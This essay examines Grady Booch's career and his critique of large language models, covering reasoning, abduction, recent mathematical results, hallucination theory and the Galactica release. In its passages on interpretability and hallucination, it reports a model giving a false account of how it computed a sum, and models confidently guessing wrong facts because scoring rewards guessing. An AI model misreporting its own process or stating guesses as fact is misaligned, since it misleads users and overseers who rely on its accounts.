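# Grady Booch's critique of large language models and generative AI hype

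## Who Grady Booch is and what he has said about language models

Grady Booch is an American software engineer and one of the three creators of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software design. Since late 2022 he has been a persistent public critic of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that LLMs produce fluent text without reasoning or understanding, and that the companies selling them promise far more than the technology can deliver. He sometimes extends this criticism to generative AI as a whole, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content.

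### From the Booch method to IBM

Booch grew up in Amarillo, Texas, graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1977 and went to work at Vandenberg Air Force Base, where one of his projects linked about 32 minicomputers. Programmers then mostly broke a problem into procedures, and many procedures shared the same data. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software architecture with Grady Booch* (2024), a podcast interview, he recalled that every machine at Vandenberg had a daily printout of the shared data on its side, because the data kept changing. The Booch method, which he developed while helping defence contractors adopt the programming language Ada, organises a program around objects instead of procedures. Each object combines data with the operations allowed to use it. A bank account object, for example, holds its own balance and the only code that can change it. The idea is now so common that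 most programmers don't notice it. Booch concedes that the early enthusiasts, himself included, relied too heavily on inheritance, which lets one class of objects reuse another's code.

In the early 1980s Booch founded Rational Software with two Academy classmates. The company later brought in James Rumbaugh and Ivar Jacobson, who had their own methods, and the three merged their notations into UML. Booch meant UML to help people think, and expected them to throw most of their diagrams away. Others then pushed version 2.0 towards a programming language, which he considers a profound mistake. The IEEE Computer Society (2016) gave him its Computer Pioneer Award for the modelling work that led to UML.

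Booch brings a focus on architecture from his career to what he says about AI. He uses "architecture" to mean the design decisions that shape a system and are hardest to change later. When he says that LLMs have the wrong architecture, he means that more data and computing power won't fix them.

IBM bought Rational in 2003 and lists Booch among the Fellows it named that year. He compares the rank to academic tenure. He appears to have left IBM Research in December 2025, but his current status is unclear. The show notes for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, a second interview from February 2026, still list him as IBM's Chief Scientist for Software Engineering. The speaker page of the conference Nerdearla does too, while the aggregator TeamDay's *Grady Booch* lists him as "IBM Fellow Emeritus".

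The question matters because IBM sells generative AI. In July, IBM (2026) announced new multi-agent features for IBM Bob, its AI coding platform, and in the 2024 interview Booch said he was giving "architectural adult supervision" to the company's LLM work. So most of his criticism dates from years when he worked for a vendor. It's hard to say whether that interest would make him more or less critical of LLMs. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with IBM, but his claim that LLMs do not reason applies equally to the models IBM sells.

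### Watson and Self

In the 2024 interview, Booch anticipates the objection that a designer of diagrams isn't qualified to judge AI, and he answers it with two pieces of work. Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution* is an automatic transcript of that interview.

The first concerns Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. David Ferrucci, who led its development, asked Booch to give a lecture in his place. Booch agreed on condition that he could choose the topic. He chose Watson's architecture, found that nobody had written it down, and spent several months documenting it with the team. Watson was a pipeline that passed each question through a series of stages, bringing together many separate statistical programs. Unlike LLMs, it was not a neural network.

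IBM then asked him to lead a roughly year-long study of how to use the technology commercially. By his account, he told management that Watson was "pretty cool" but had known limits, and that the company should be careful about hyping it. When a vice-president talked over him in a briefing for the chief executive, Booch told the man he was wrong. IBM did not invite him to join the Watson business, which he says ended up "bleeding cash".

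Booch tells this story to show that he was right, and he is its only source. He was also less of an outsider than the story suggests, since the IEEE Computer Society's 2016 announcement gives his title as Chief Scientist for "Software Engineering and Watson/M". If his memory is right, he recognised overselling early, while working at a company that was doing it. The episode is much weaker evidence about LLMs, because Watson worked on different principles and LLMs may not share its limits.

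Booch's second piece of work was Self, an architecture he designed around 2014. An IBM team had built a robot concierge for Hilton hotels on Watson technology and asked him to improve it. That work led him to NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had a humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, on the International Space Station and was considering missions to Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a crew would have to carry some of mission control's knowledge with it. NASA also wanted robots that could help astronauts build habitats on the surface. Booch designed Self for both purposes.

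Self is a neurosymbolic system, which means it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Booch borrowed three ideas for it. The first, Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", treats a mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. The second, Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, controls a robot through layers that each tie sensing directly to action, with higher layers able to override lower ones. The third is Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loop", in which a system's description of the world comes to include the system itself. Working with NASA, the team used Self to let people instruct Robonaut 2 to do tasks such as cleaning a filter or carrying out a scientific procedure. At its peak, the project had 35 people, and Woodside, an Australian oil and gas company, wanted similar robots for its rigs. Booch says IBM then dismissed everyone on the project except him.

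He gives no measured results for Self, so it isn't evidence that a neurosymbolic design does better than an LLM, but it does explain where his preferences come from. Self also reflects his commitment to embodied cognition, the view that minds like ours depend on having a body that senses and acts in the world. By the 2024 interview, he had been studying the organisation of the brain with neuroscientists for about six years. This work is not the same as training a language model, which he doesn't claim to have done.

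### How a large language model produces text

An LLM is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying and adding. Software first splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Nearly all the probability falls on "Armstrong" after "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil", but it is spread over a dozen candidates after "My favourite colour is". The program picks one token, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, producing even a whole essay one token at a time.

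The network's numbers start random. In training, the network predicts the next token in a human-written passage, and an algorithm adjusts every number slightly to make the right token more probable. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* likens the process to a fill-in-the-blank word game. Over trillions of rounds, the network learns grammar, then facts and styles, then common patterns of argument, because all of these improve its predictions. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and can search the web or run code.

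The basic loop does not check sentences against the world, so a model can present a false statement as fact, an error known as a hallucination. Booch calls an LLM an "unreliable narrator", a term from literary criticism for a storyteller whose account the reader cannot trust. He also uses "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and co-authors for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Evidence of errors supports the first label but does not establish the second, which implies that the model understands nothing. An unreliable narrator may still understand the story.

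His arguments use a few more terms. *Scaling* means improving models by using more data, more computing power and larger networks. Researchers measure the gains with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and they call an ability *emergent* if smaller models appear to lack it and larger ones have it. *Abductive reasoning* means forming a new explanation for an observation. A doctor reasons abductively when she sees cholera cases cluster round one street pump and proposes that water carries the disease. Deduction only draws out what given premises imply, and induction generalises from cases.

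*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though definitions differ. Booch avoids the term because he considers it imprecise and emotionally loaded. He prefers to speak of a spectrum from intelligence through consciousness to sentience and sapience.

### The statements in order

- 17 November 2022: Booch criticises Galactica, Meta's language model for science, on Twitter, on the day that Meta, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), took down the public demo, two weeks before ChatGPT.
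- Early 2023: in a written dialogue with Gary Marcus, a scientist and fellow critic of LLMs, he argues that AGI is generations away.
- 4 December 2024: in his first interview with The Pragmatic Engineer he calls LLMs unreliable narrators "by the very nature of their architecture".
- 29 August 2025: he discusses overhyped AI and security holes in machine-written code in Rock the JVM's *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing* (2025).
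- 23 September 2025: Booch writes on the social network Bluesky that software whose output must always be accurate needs a very different architecture from software whose output can be "just good enough".
- 13 November 2025: he posts the line "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift."
- 4 February 2026: in the second Pragmatic Engineer interview, which StationLM dates, he answers a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the replacement of software engineers.
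- 7 February 2026: he tells Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), another podcast, that LLMs are incapable of abductive reasoning.
- Around September 2026: he dismisses a paper on Bluesky, probably *The End of Software Engineering* (2026), which argues that AI agents are restructuring how software works.
- 20 October 2026: Leanpub (2026) launches a guide for AI architects by Shweta Vohra with a foreword by Booch, though the announcement quotes none of it.

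The date of the Marcus dialogue is inferred from its text, which mentions error-filled articles that the news site CNET had produced with AI, describes the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) as ubiquitous in 2023, and treats that year's events as still to come. The two podcasts of February 2026 are Booch's last detailed statements on LLMs, so how he would respond to the AI results of the following ten months is mostly unknown.

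### What he does not say

Booch criticizes LLMs but also sees value in them. When asked about them in 2024, he first called them "pretty freaking cool" and then said they have valid uses. By February 2026 he was using Claude for code in Swift, Python, PHP and JavaScript, and told Oxide and Friends that "it's been great for me".

Booch expects that people will someday build a synthetic mind. "The mind is computable", he wrote in the dialogue with Marcus, and he expected astonishing progress within a few decades on deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. His disagreement with Marcus was mostly about timing: Marcus thought AGI quite possible before 2100, Booch thought it would take longer, and they bet a pizza on it. Booch thinks researchers still lack a way to fit the parts of a mind into a whole. A machine that reasons would therefore refute him only if it were an LLM, or a system built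 around one, that succeeded by an approach he thinks cannot work.

On Oxide and Friends, Booch said he worries about billionaires who want to use AI tools to increase their power, not about superintelligence.

### The quality of the record

Booch has made much of his case in posts of a sentence or two, which state a conclusion without the argument. He has not set it out in a book or research paper. Some posts have disappeared, and others are hard to reach without an account. He joined Bluesky only in April 2023, so all his posts during the Galactica affair were on Twitter.

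Booch explains his reasoning more fully on podcasts, but the readable versions are automatic transcripts with many garbled words. Coconote has "Mooch method" for "Booch method" and "Hofstetter" for "Hofstadter". The StationLM transcript of Oxide and Friends has him calling LLMs at their worst "a bullshit general sales", presumably an error for "bullshit generator at scale", since he had used a very similar phrase in 2024. People mishear him too. SQLServerCentral's *Unreliable Narrators* reports him as saying that LLMs navigate "a very large lake in space", when he had said "latent space", the internal numerical map on which a network places related words and ideas close together.

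Machine-written summaries introduce another kind of error. StationLM's summary, for example, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among Anthropic's leaders. The claim about abductive reasoning does have a second source, the Oxide and Friends episode notes, though the hosts say they wrote those notes with some help from an LLM.

The dialogue with Marcus is the most reliable source because both men wrote their own parts and approved the result. It is also among the oldest, dating from ChatGPT's first months. Quoting it takes care because the two agree so often that their views are easy to confuse. For example, only Marcus predicted in it that an LLM would cause a death for the first time in 2023.

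## The argument from how the models are built: no reasoning, no understanding

Booch thinks the design of an LLM limits what it can ever do, however good its output looks. He gives five reasons in his interviews and the dialogue with Marcus: LLMs only navigate patterns in text, their artificial neurons are crude, they have no body, scaling won't supply what they lack, and they cannot form new theories. Most of these support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The last is the hardest to dismiss, and by February 2026 he had narrowed his case against LLM reasoning to that claim.

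### Patterns in text

In the 2024 interview that Coconote transcribed, Booch says LLMs produce coherent text by navigating a latent space, an internal map of related words and ideas that training on the internet has made very complex. He concludes that they are unreliable by design, and adds that they "do not reason" and "do not understand."

The point about reliability is sound, since next-token prediction has no built-in check on truth and later training only reduces the errors. The point about reasoning doesn't follow, because "navigating a latent space" describes only the medium in which a network computes, much as "moving electric charge around" describes the medium in which a calculator adds. Whether an LLM reasons depends on which computations it carries out in that space.

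Booch borrows the label "stochastic parrot" from Bender and her co-authors, and there is a more careful argument behind it. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two castaways' islands and learns to imitate one castaway's messages. Then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and has only patterns to work from. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

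Critics reply that the best way to predict text is often to model whatever the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a small example in 2022, when they trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. The network's internal activity encoded the state of the board, and when they altered the encoded position, its predicted moves changed to match. So the network had learned more than which move tends to follow which. Bender and Koller's argument is mainly about a separate question, which is how that internal encoding connects to a real board.

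### Brains and bodies

Booch calls artificial neurons "an echo of a whisper" of organic ones. He points to cortical columns (small vertical groups of cells in the brain's outer layer), to the tangled circuits around the thalamus, and to hormones, which seem to be another way of passing messages. An LLM just stacks similar layers. These differences are a good reason to doubt that an LLM works like a human mind, but Booch never identifies the feature of the brain that reasoning requires. He also believes that the mind is computable and that other kinds of intelligence may exist. Both beliefs weaken any argument that an LLM can't reason because it is unlike a brain.

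One of Booch's own examples weakens this argument. In the dialogue that Marcus published, he says that scientists have mapped the whole neural network of a common worm, but no armies of artificial worms have followed. If a complete wiring diagram has helped so little in reproducing a worm's abilities, we can't determine what an LLM can do from a diagram of its layers either.

His argument about bodies has a firmer factual basis. He says human intelligence grew through sensing the world and acting in it, while LLMs are "sensory sparse". Many current models accept pictures, speech and video as well as text, but most have no way to push an object and detect its resistance. This plausibly matters for judging whether a shelf will hold, but is much less likely to matter for number theory.

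### Scaling

In early 2023, Booch told Marcus that "scale is not enough". By late 2024 he thought that he and Marcus were seeing diminishing returns, and he said that anyone who needs a nuclear power plant to build a system probably has the wrong architecture. But a method that uses a lot of energy can still work, even if it is expensive.

This did badly as a forecast of a plateau. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked leading models a few years ago because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

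Booch could reply that developers did more than enlarge networks in those years. They trained models on problems with checkable answers, let them write out long reasoning, and connected them to tools. A software architect could fairly call an LLM with a code runner and a proof checker a new architecture, and in 2024 Booch mentioned a "constellation of LLMs" combined with non-neural parts as a project that needs architectural thought. But the core of these systems is still a network that predicts tokens. If every successful addition counts as the missing architecture, the claim that LLMs have the wrong one becomes very hard to test. Success in mathematics doesn't refute the more specific claim he made to Marcus, that transformers won't add up to a whole mind because nobody knows how to fit the parts together.

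### From "do not reason" to "no abduction"

In the 2023 dialogue, Booch treated induction, deduction and abduction as parts of intelligence and expected great progress on all three within decades. In December 2024, he flatly denied that LLMs reason. In February 2026, he told Oxide and Friends that LLMs can do induction and deduction but are "architecturally incapable" of abduction. Deduction is reasoning by any ordinary definition, so the 2026 statement contradicts the 2024 one, though he didn't remark on the change.

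The evidence supports his concession. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", they found internal activity that represented Texas, which the question never mentions. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the middle step helped to produce the answer, because the swap would not have changed a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

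The same study also partly supports Booch. When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Internally, it had run two processes in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined the last digit. Its explanation of a correct answer was therefore false, which fits the label "unreliable narrator" very well. The researchers could also explain the model's processing satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the study doesn't show that all of its answers come from such tidy steps.

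*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The models handled small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped.

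Alex Lawsen answered with a paper that listed Claude as a co-author. He later described it as a joke containing mistakes, but two of its points still deserve attention. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model could only fail them. Models that failed to list every Hanoi move could also write a short program that printed the moves correctly. Most people would slip somewhere in a thousand moves too, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. The Apple result does show that these models were poor at carrying out a long procedure exactly without tools. That is a serious weakness in an engineering component, but it only limits how far the models can reason.

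### Cells, viruses and models that stop in the past

On the podcast Oxide and Friends, Booch explained abduction by imagining an LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s. He said it "would never have discovered cells and viruses" because they were outside its training data.

This is wrong about cells, which the model's training text would have described. Robert Hooke described cells in cork in 1665, and in 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann set out the theory that plants and animals consist of them.

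Viruses are a better example, but the test is still unfair. In 1892 Dmitri Ivanovsky passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through a porcelain filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, and the sap still infected healthy plants. In 1898 Martinus Beijerinck concluded that the cause was a new kind of agent that multiplies only in living tissue. Nobody in 1850 had that filter or that result, so a human scientist limited to the same library would also have failed. A fair test would give the model the literature up to 1892 and Ivanovsky's result, and ask it to explain the result. Even a good scientist would find that hard, since Ivanovsky himself suspected a bacterial toxin.

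Researchers have begun to build models that could take such tests. They have to train these models from scratch because, as Varnum and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*, telling a modern LLM to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later. The closest match to Booch's example is TimeCapsuleLLM, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes as a set of models trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875. The largest has 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is tiny by current standards. The models can continue a text but can't hold a conversation.

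The historical models are so weak that it is hard to learn anything about architecture from them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by the number of bits each needs to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. TimeCapsuleLLM needs 1.65 bits on text from before its cut-off, while Meta's Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, needs 0.86. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, but a model that predicts text from its own period this poorly would miss a discovery whatever its architecture.

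A stronger candidate is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on such text, which predates digital computers, could learn to program. They showed each model a few Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones with the same architecture, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests a grasp of inverse functions, and they report slow, steady improvement as the models grow.

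This result is modest, but it counts against Booch's explanation. The training data contained no Python, yet a few examples were enough for the model to do something new with it. That doesn't amount to forming a theory. Levine and colleagues also raise a question from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Anyone who tries this will have to check that later text hasn't leaked into the training data. Despite its filters, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

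### What counts as abduction

Abduction can be much more ordinary than a doctor's discovery that cholera came from a street pump. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the example of someone who finds white beans on a table, next to a bag known to hold only white beans, and guesses that they came from the bag. The guess explains the beans, but it may be wrong.

LLMs make guesses of this kind all the time. A coding assistant that reads an error log and suggests that two programs wrote to the same file at once has inferred a cause from an effect. So the claim that LLMs can't do abduction is wrong if abduction includes ordinary diagnosis. But Booch defines abduction as "the production of theories from data", which is more demanding because the rule itself has to be new. He says LLMs can't do this because they have "no theory from which they can build". That can't be the whole explanation,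 since abduction is supposed to produce the theory. He may mean that an LLM has no explicit account of the world that it could revise when it encounters something surprising.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, defends nearly the same position in much more detail, using general relativity as a test case. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity had one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started from the thought that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. He then imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy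 thinks a current LLM could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them, because it has no physical experience to imagine from.

This is a historical case study, not an experiment, and its reasoning has a weakness. The lack of prediction errors matters for training, but a trained model can look for contradictions between theories, and Zahavy grants that it might notice the clash between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. He doubts that an LLM would think of a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's equations, since no data called for one, but he classifies proposing one as deduction. He defines deduction as guaranteeing its conclusion, which an analogy with Maxwell does not do, so the proposal looks much more like abduction. He wants models that can act inside realistic simulated worlds and expects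 that to supply the missing step, so he is not rejecting neural networks as such.

Direct tests of abduction have given mixed results. Zahavy cites ARC-AGI as a test of the logical part of abduction, though not the physical part. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. Leading models now solve most of these puzzles. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) built a test called Elenchos, in which a model must infer the hidden hypothesis that explains observed behaviour. They found that models notice the signs but fail to identify the cause. Models may do well when a puzzle makes clear what kind of rule to look for, and badly when they have to work that out too.

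A result in physics shows how thin the line between induction and forming a theory can be. Four physicists had worked out by hand how small numbers of gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) interact, but their expressions grew rapidly more complicated with each gluon they added. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. A second version of the model proved it in about 12 hours. One of the four, Alexandru Lupsasca, worked at OpenAI and had expected the problem to stump the model, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. Booch could call this induction, since the model went from cases to a general rule, but the model also produced something very like a theory from data.

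### Does proving theorems need abduction?

djbinder writes that in the few months before December 2026, AIs and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. The largest single release came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI reported full solutions for 63% of those and special cases for another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

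This shows that LLMs reason, if reasoning means reaching correct conclusions through long chains of inference. Whether they are capable of abduction is harder to settle. Every step in a finished proof is deductive, but logic doesn't determine which step to try or which unfamiliar object to bring in, so a mathematician has to guess what would make the theorem true. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He found it in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the trick was his, seeing that it applied to those problems was new.

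One objection is that models produce their results by brute force. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building*, a newsletter essay, suggests that they replace abduction with a great many guesses and a reliable way to check them. OpenAI's model produced a result for fewer than one problem in ten, which lends this some support. But the model must have been choosing which paths to try. A proof of 20 steps with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible paths, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Brute-force search is better suited to finding counterexamples, but these made up only 21% of the 372 results.

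Booch can still argue that answering a question differs from finding a new way to look at the world. In mathematics someone else had already stated the conjectures, whereas Einstein, as Zahavy points out, had no theorem to prove. UVA Darden's *AI Is Great at "Normal Science," but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People* (2026) draws this distinction in the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who contrasted puzzle-solving within a framework with revolutions that replace it. The article proposes that an accumulation of problems current AI should be able to solve, but can't, would be a sign that it has reached its limit. In mathematics the opposite happened within months. Whether an LLM can produce a new framework is unknown, and most human scientists never do. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers, and expects that mathematicians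 who understood them could use them to do new things. That is already more than one would expect from Booch's account of extrapolation.

### Understanding is a separate question

None of this shows that LLMs understand anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook that lets him answer Chinese messages perfectly. Searle concluded that the man does not understand Chinese, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding. Zahavy calls LLMs "Chinese Rooms" because they manipulate the language of physics with no access to the things it describes. The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man and rulebook might understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this.

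Searle assumes perfect performance from the start, so no theorem can refute him, and his argument can't be used to predict that a model will fail at anything. Booch wants to use it that way, citing the lack of understanding to explain why LLMs produce nonsense and to say what they will never do. That only works if understanding affects behaviour. If it does, then behaviour is evidence of whether a model understands, including its behaviour in experiments like the one with Texas and California.

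He accepts evidence of this kind when he judges people. In the 2024 interview he says he can't be certain that his interviewer is sentient, but believes it because he has built up a theory of the man from many kinds of interaction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLM output can look like abduction while resting on a stochastic process, which is a reason to be stricter with machines. Human writing is full of reasoning, so a system that reproduces its patterns will sound as if it reasons. A fluent explanation is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from an LLM than from a person. This is the best defence of the parrot label, though it works much less well for a proof that nobody had written before than for a textbook answer.

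## What Booch draws from systems in use: false statements, Galactica and coding tools

Booch also judges LLMs by how they behave. Their record solidly supports his label "unreliable narrator", but it mostly doesn't support his view that the architecture is to blame.

### Galactica

Meta released a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it within three days. It had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific articles and promoted it as a tool for summarising papers, solving maths problems and writing encyclopaedia entries. Scientists began posting its mistakes within hours of the release. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (2022) reported that Galactica invented papers, sometimes crediting them to real researchers, and produced a history of bears in space as readily as an article on protein complexes.

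*Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that Booch called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale" and added that it was amusing, dangerous and unethical. In the 2024 interview that Coconote transcribed, Booch recalled telling Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the work was "great stuff" but asking whether he realised its implications. By his account, LeCun dismissed the question, Booch kept raising it, and LeCun eventually blocked him on Twitter. This account relies on Booch's memory, and "great stuff" is much warmer than the verdict he posted at the time.

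LeCun had written on launch day that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". When the demo went down, he complained that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it", and he shared a post that blamed critics for the loss. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) that Meta itself had decided to take the demo down. LeCun's better argument, which he also made at the time, was that the misuse people feared from LLMs had largely not happened. In August 2024 he accused Booch, Marcus and the computer scientist Michael Black of killing Galactica, and said that LLMs had since helped scientific publishing, if anything. That is hard to check, because convincing fake papers go unnoticed.

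In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2022) praised the science and noted that the model did well on mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions, which is hard to reconcile with Booch's phrase "statistical nonsense". But he wished Meta had assessed the possible harms before releasing it, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also thought distrust of Meta explained part of the anger, since Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism.

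A year later Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, explained the release in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). He said the team had only eight people and, under the workload, ended up "releasing demo of a base model without checks". A base model is an LLM before the further training on good answers and people's ratings. The team put four disclaimers about hallucinations on the demo and hoped to learn what scientists would ask, partly to guide that further training. Booch was right to criticise the release, but Galactica was an unfinished LLM, so its failure is weak evidence of what finished ones must be like.

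### Why models state falsehoods

In the dialogue with Marcus a few months later, Booch made much the same charge against ChatGPT, which had been through the further training. He contrasted it with a dead scientist's avatar in the film *I, Robot*, which answers any well-formed question truthfully. He said that ChatGPT "demonstrably produces bullshit at scale", but left the demonstration for another time. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide it. If Booch means the word in that sense, judging his claim requires knowing how the models come to give false answers, as well as how many they give.

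*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of models' false statements. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation starts with base models. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false, and the task of sorting one kind from the other. Any base model can act as a sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

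error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. Both corrections are usually small, because erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model sorts correct spellings from misspellings almost perfectly and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training data don't contain a person's birthday, the model can only guess when it sorts correct dates from incorrect ones, and it is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so nearly everything the model writes about such birthdays will be false. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen from facts that occur exactly once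 in the training data, since many one-off facts suggest that many others are missing. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% confident.

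This undercuts Booch's claim that LLMs are unreliable "by the very nature of their architecture". The proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of human text, not just transformers or systems that predict the next word, and its conclusion that errors are inevitable applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They do accept that a particular architecture can add errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

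Booch could reasonably reply that if architecture means the decisions that are hardest to change, it surely includes the decision to fit a system to human text. Ng thought in 2022 that factual accuracy would require new training objectives or, "more likely", new architectures. Scoring rules are much easier to change, though Kalai and colleagues stress that the influential leaderboards would have to adopt the new ones. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in finding that its models' falsehoods are curable. Their proof sets a minimum error rate for base models, but it doesn't establish how much finished models' errors would fall with better scoring.

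*Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth and defines a fact as whatever could appear in the source documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this by assuming that every statement is either valid or an error. Neither version explains how a model could check a claim against the world, which Booch cares about.

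### How often chatbots were wrong in 2026

The American midterm elections prompted several tests of current chatbots. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study that the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. About 14% of the answers they got in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

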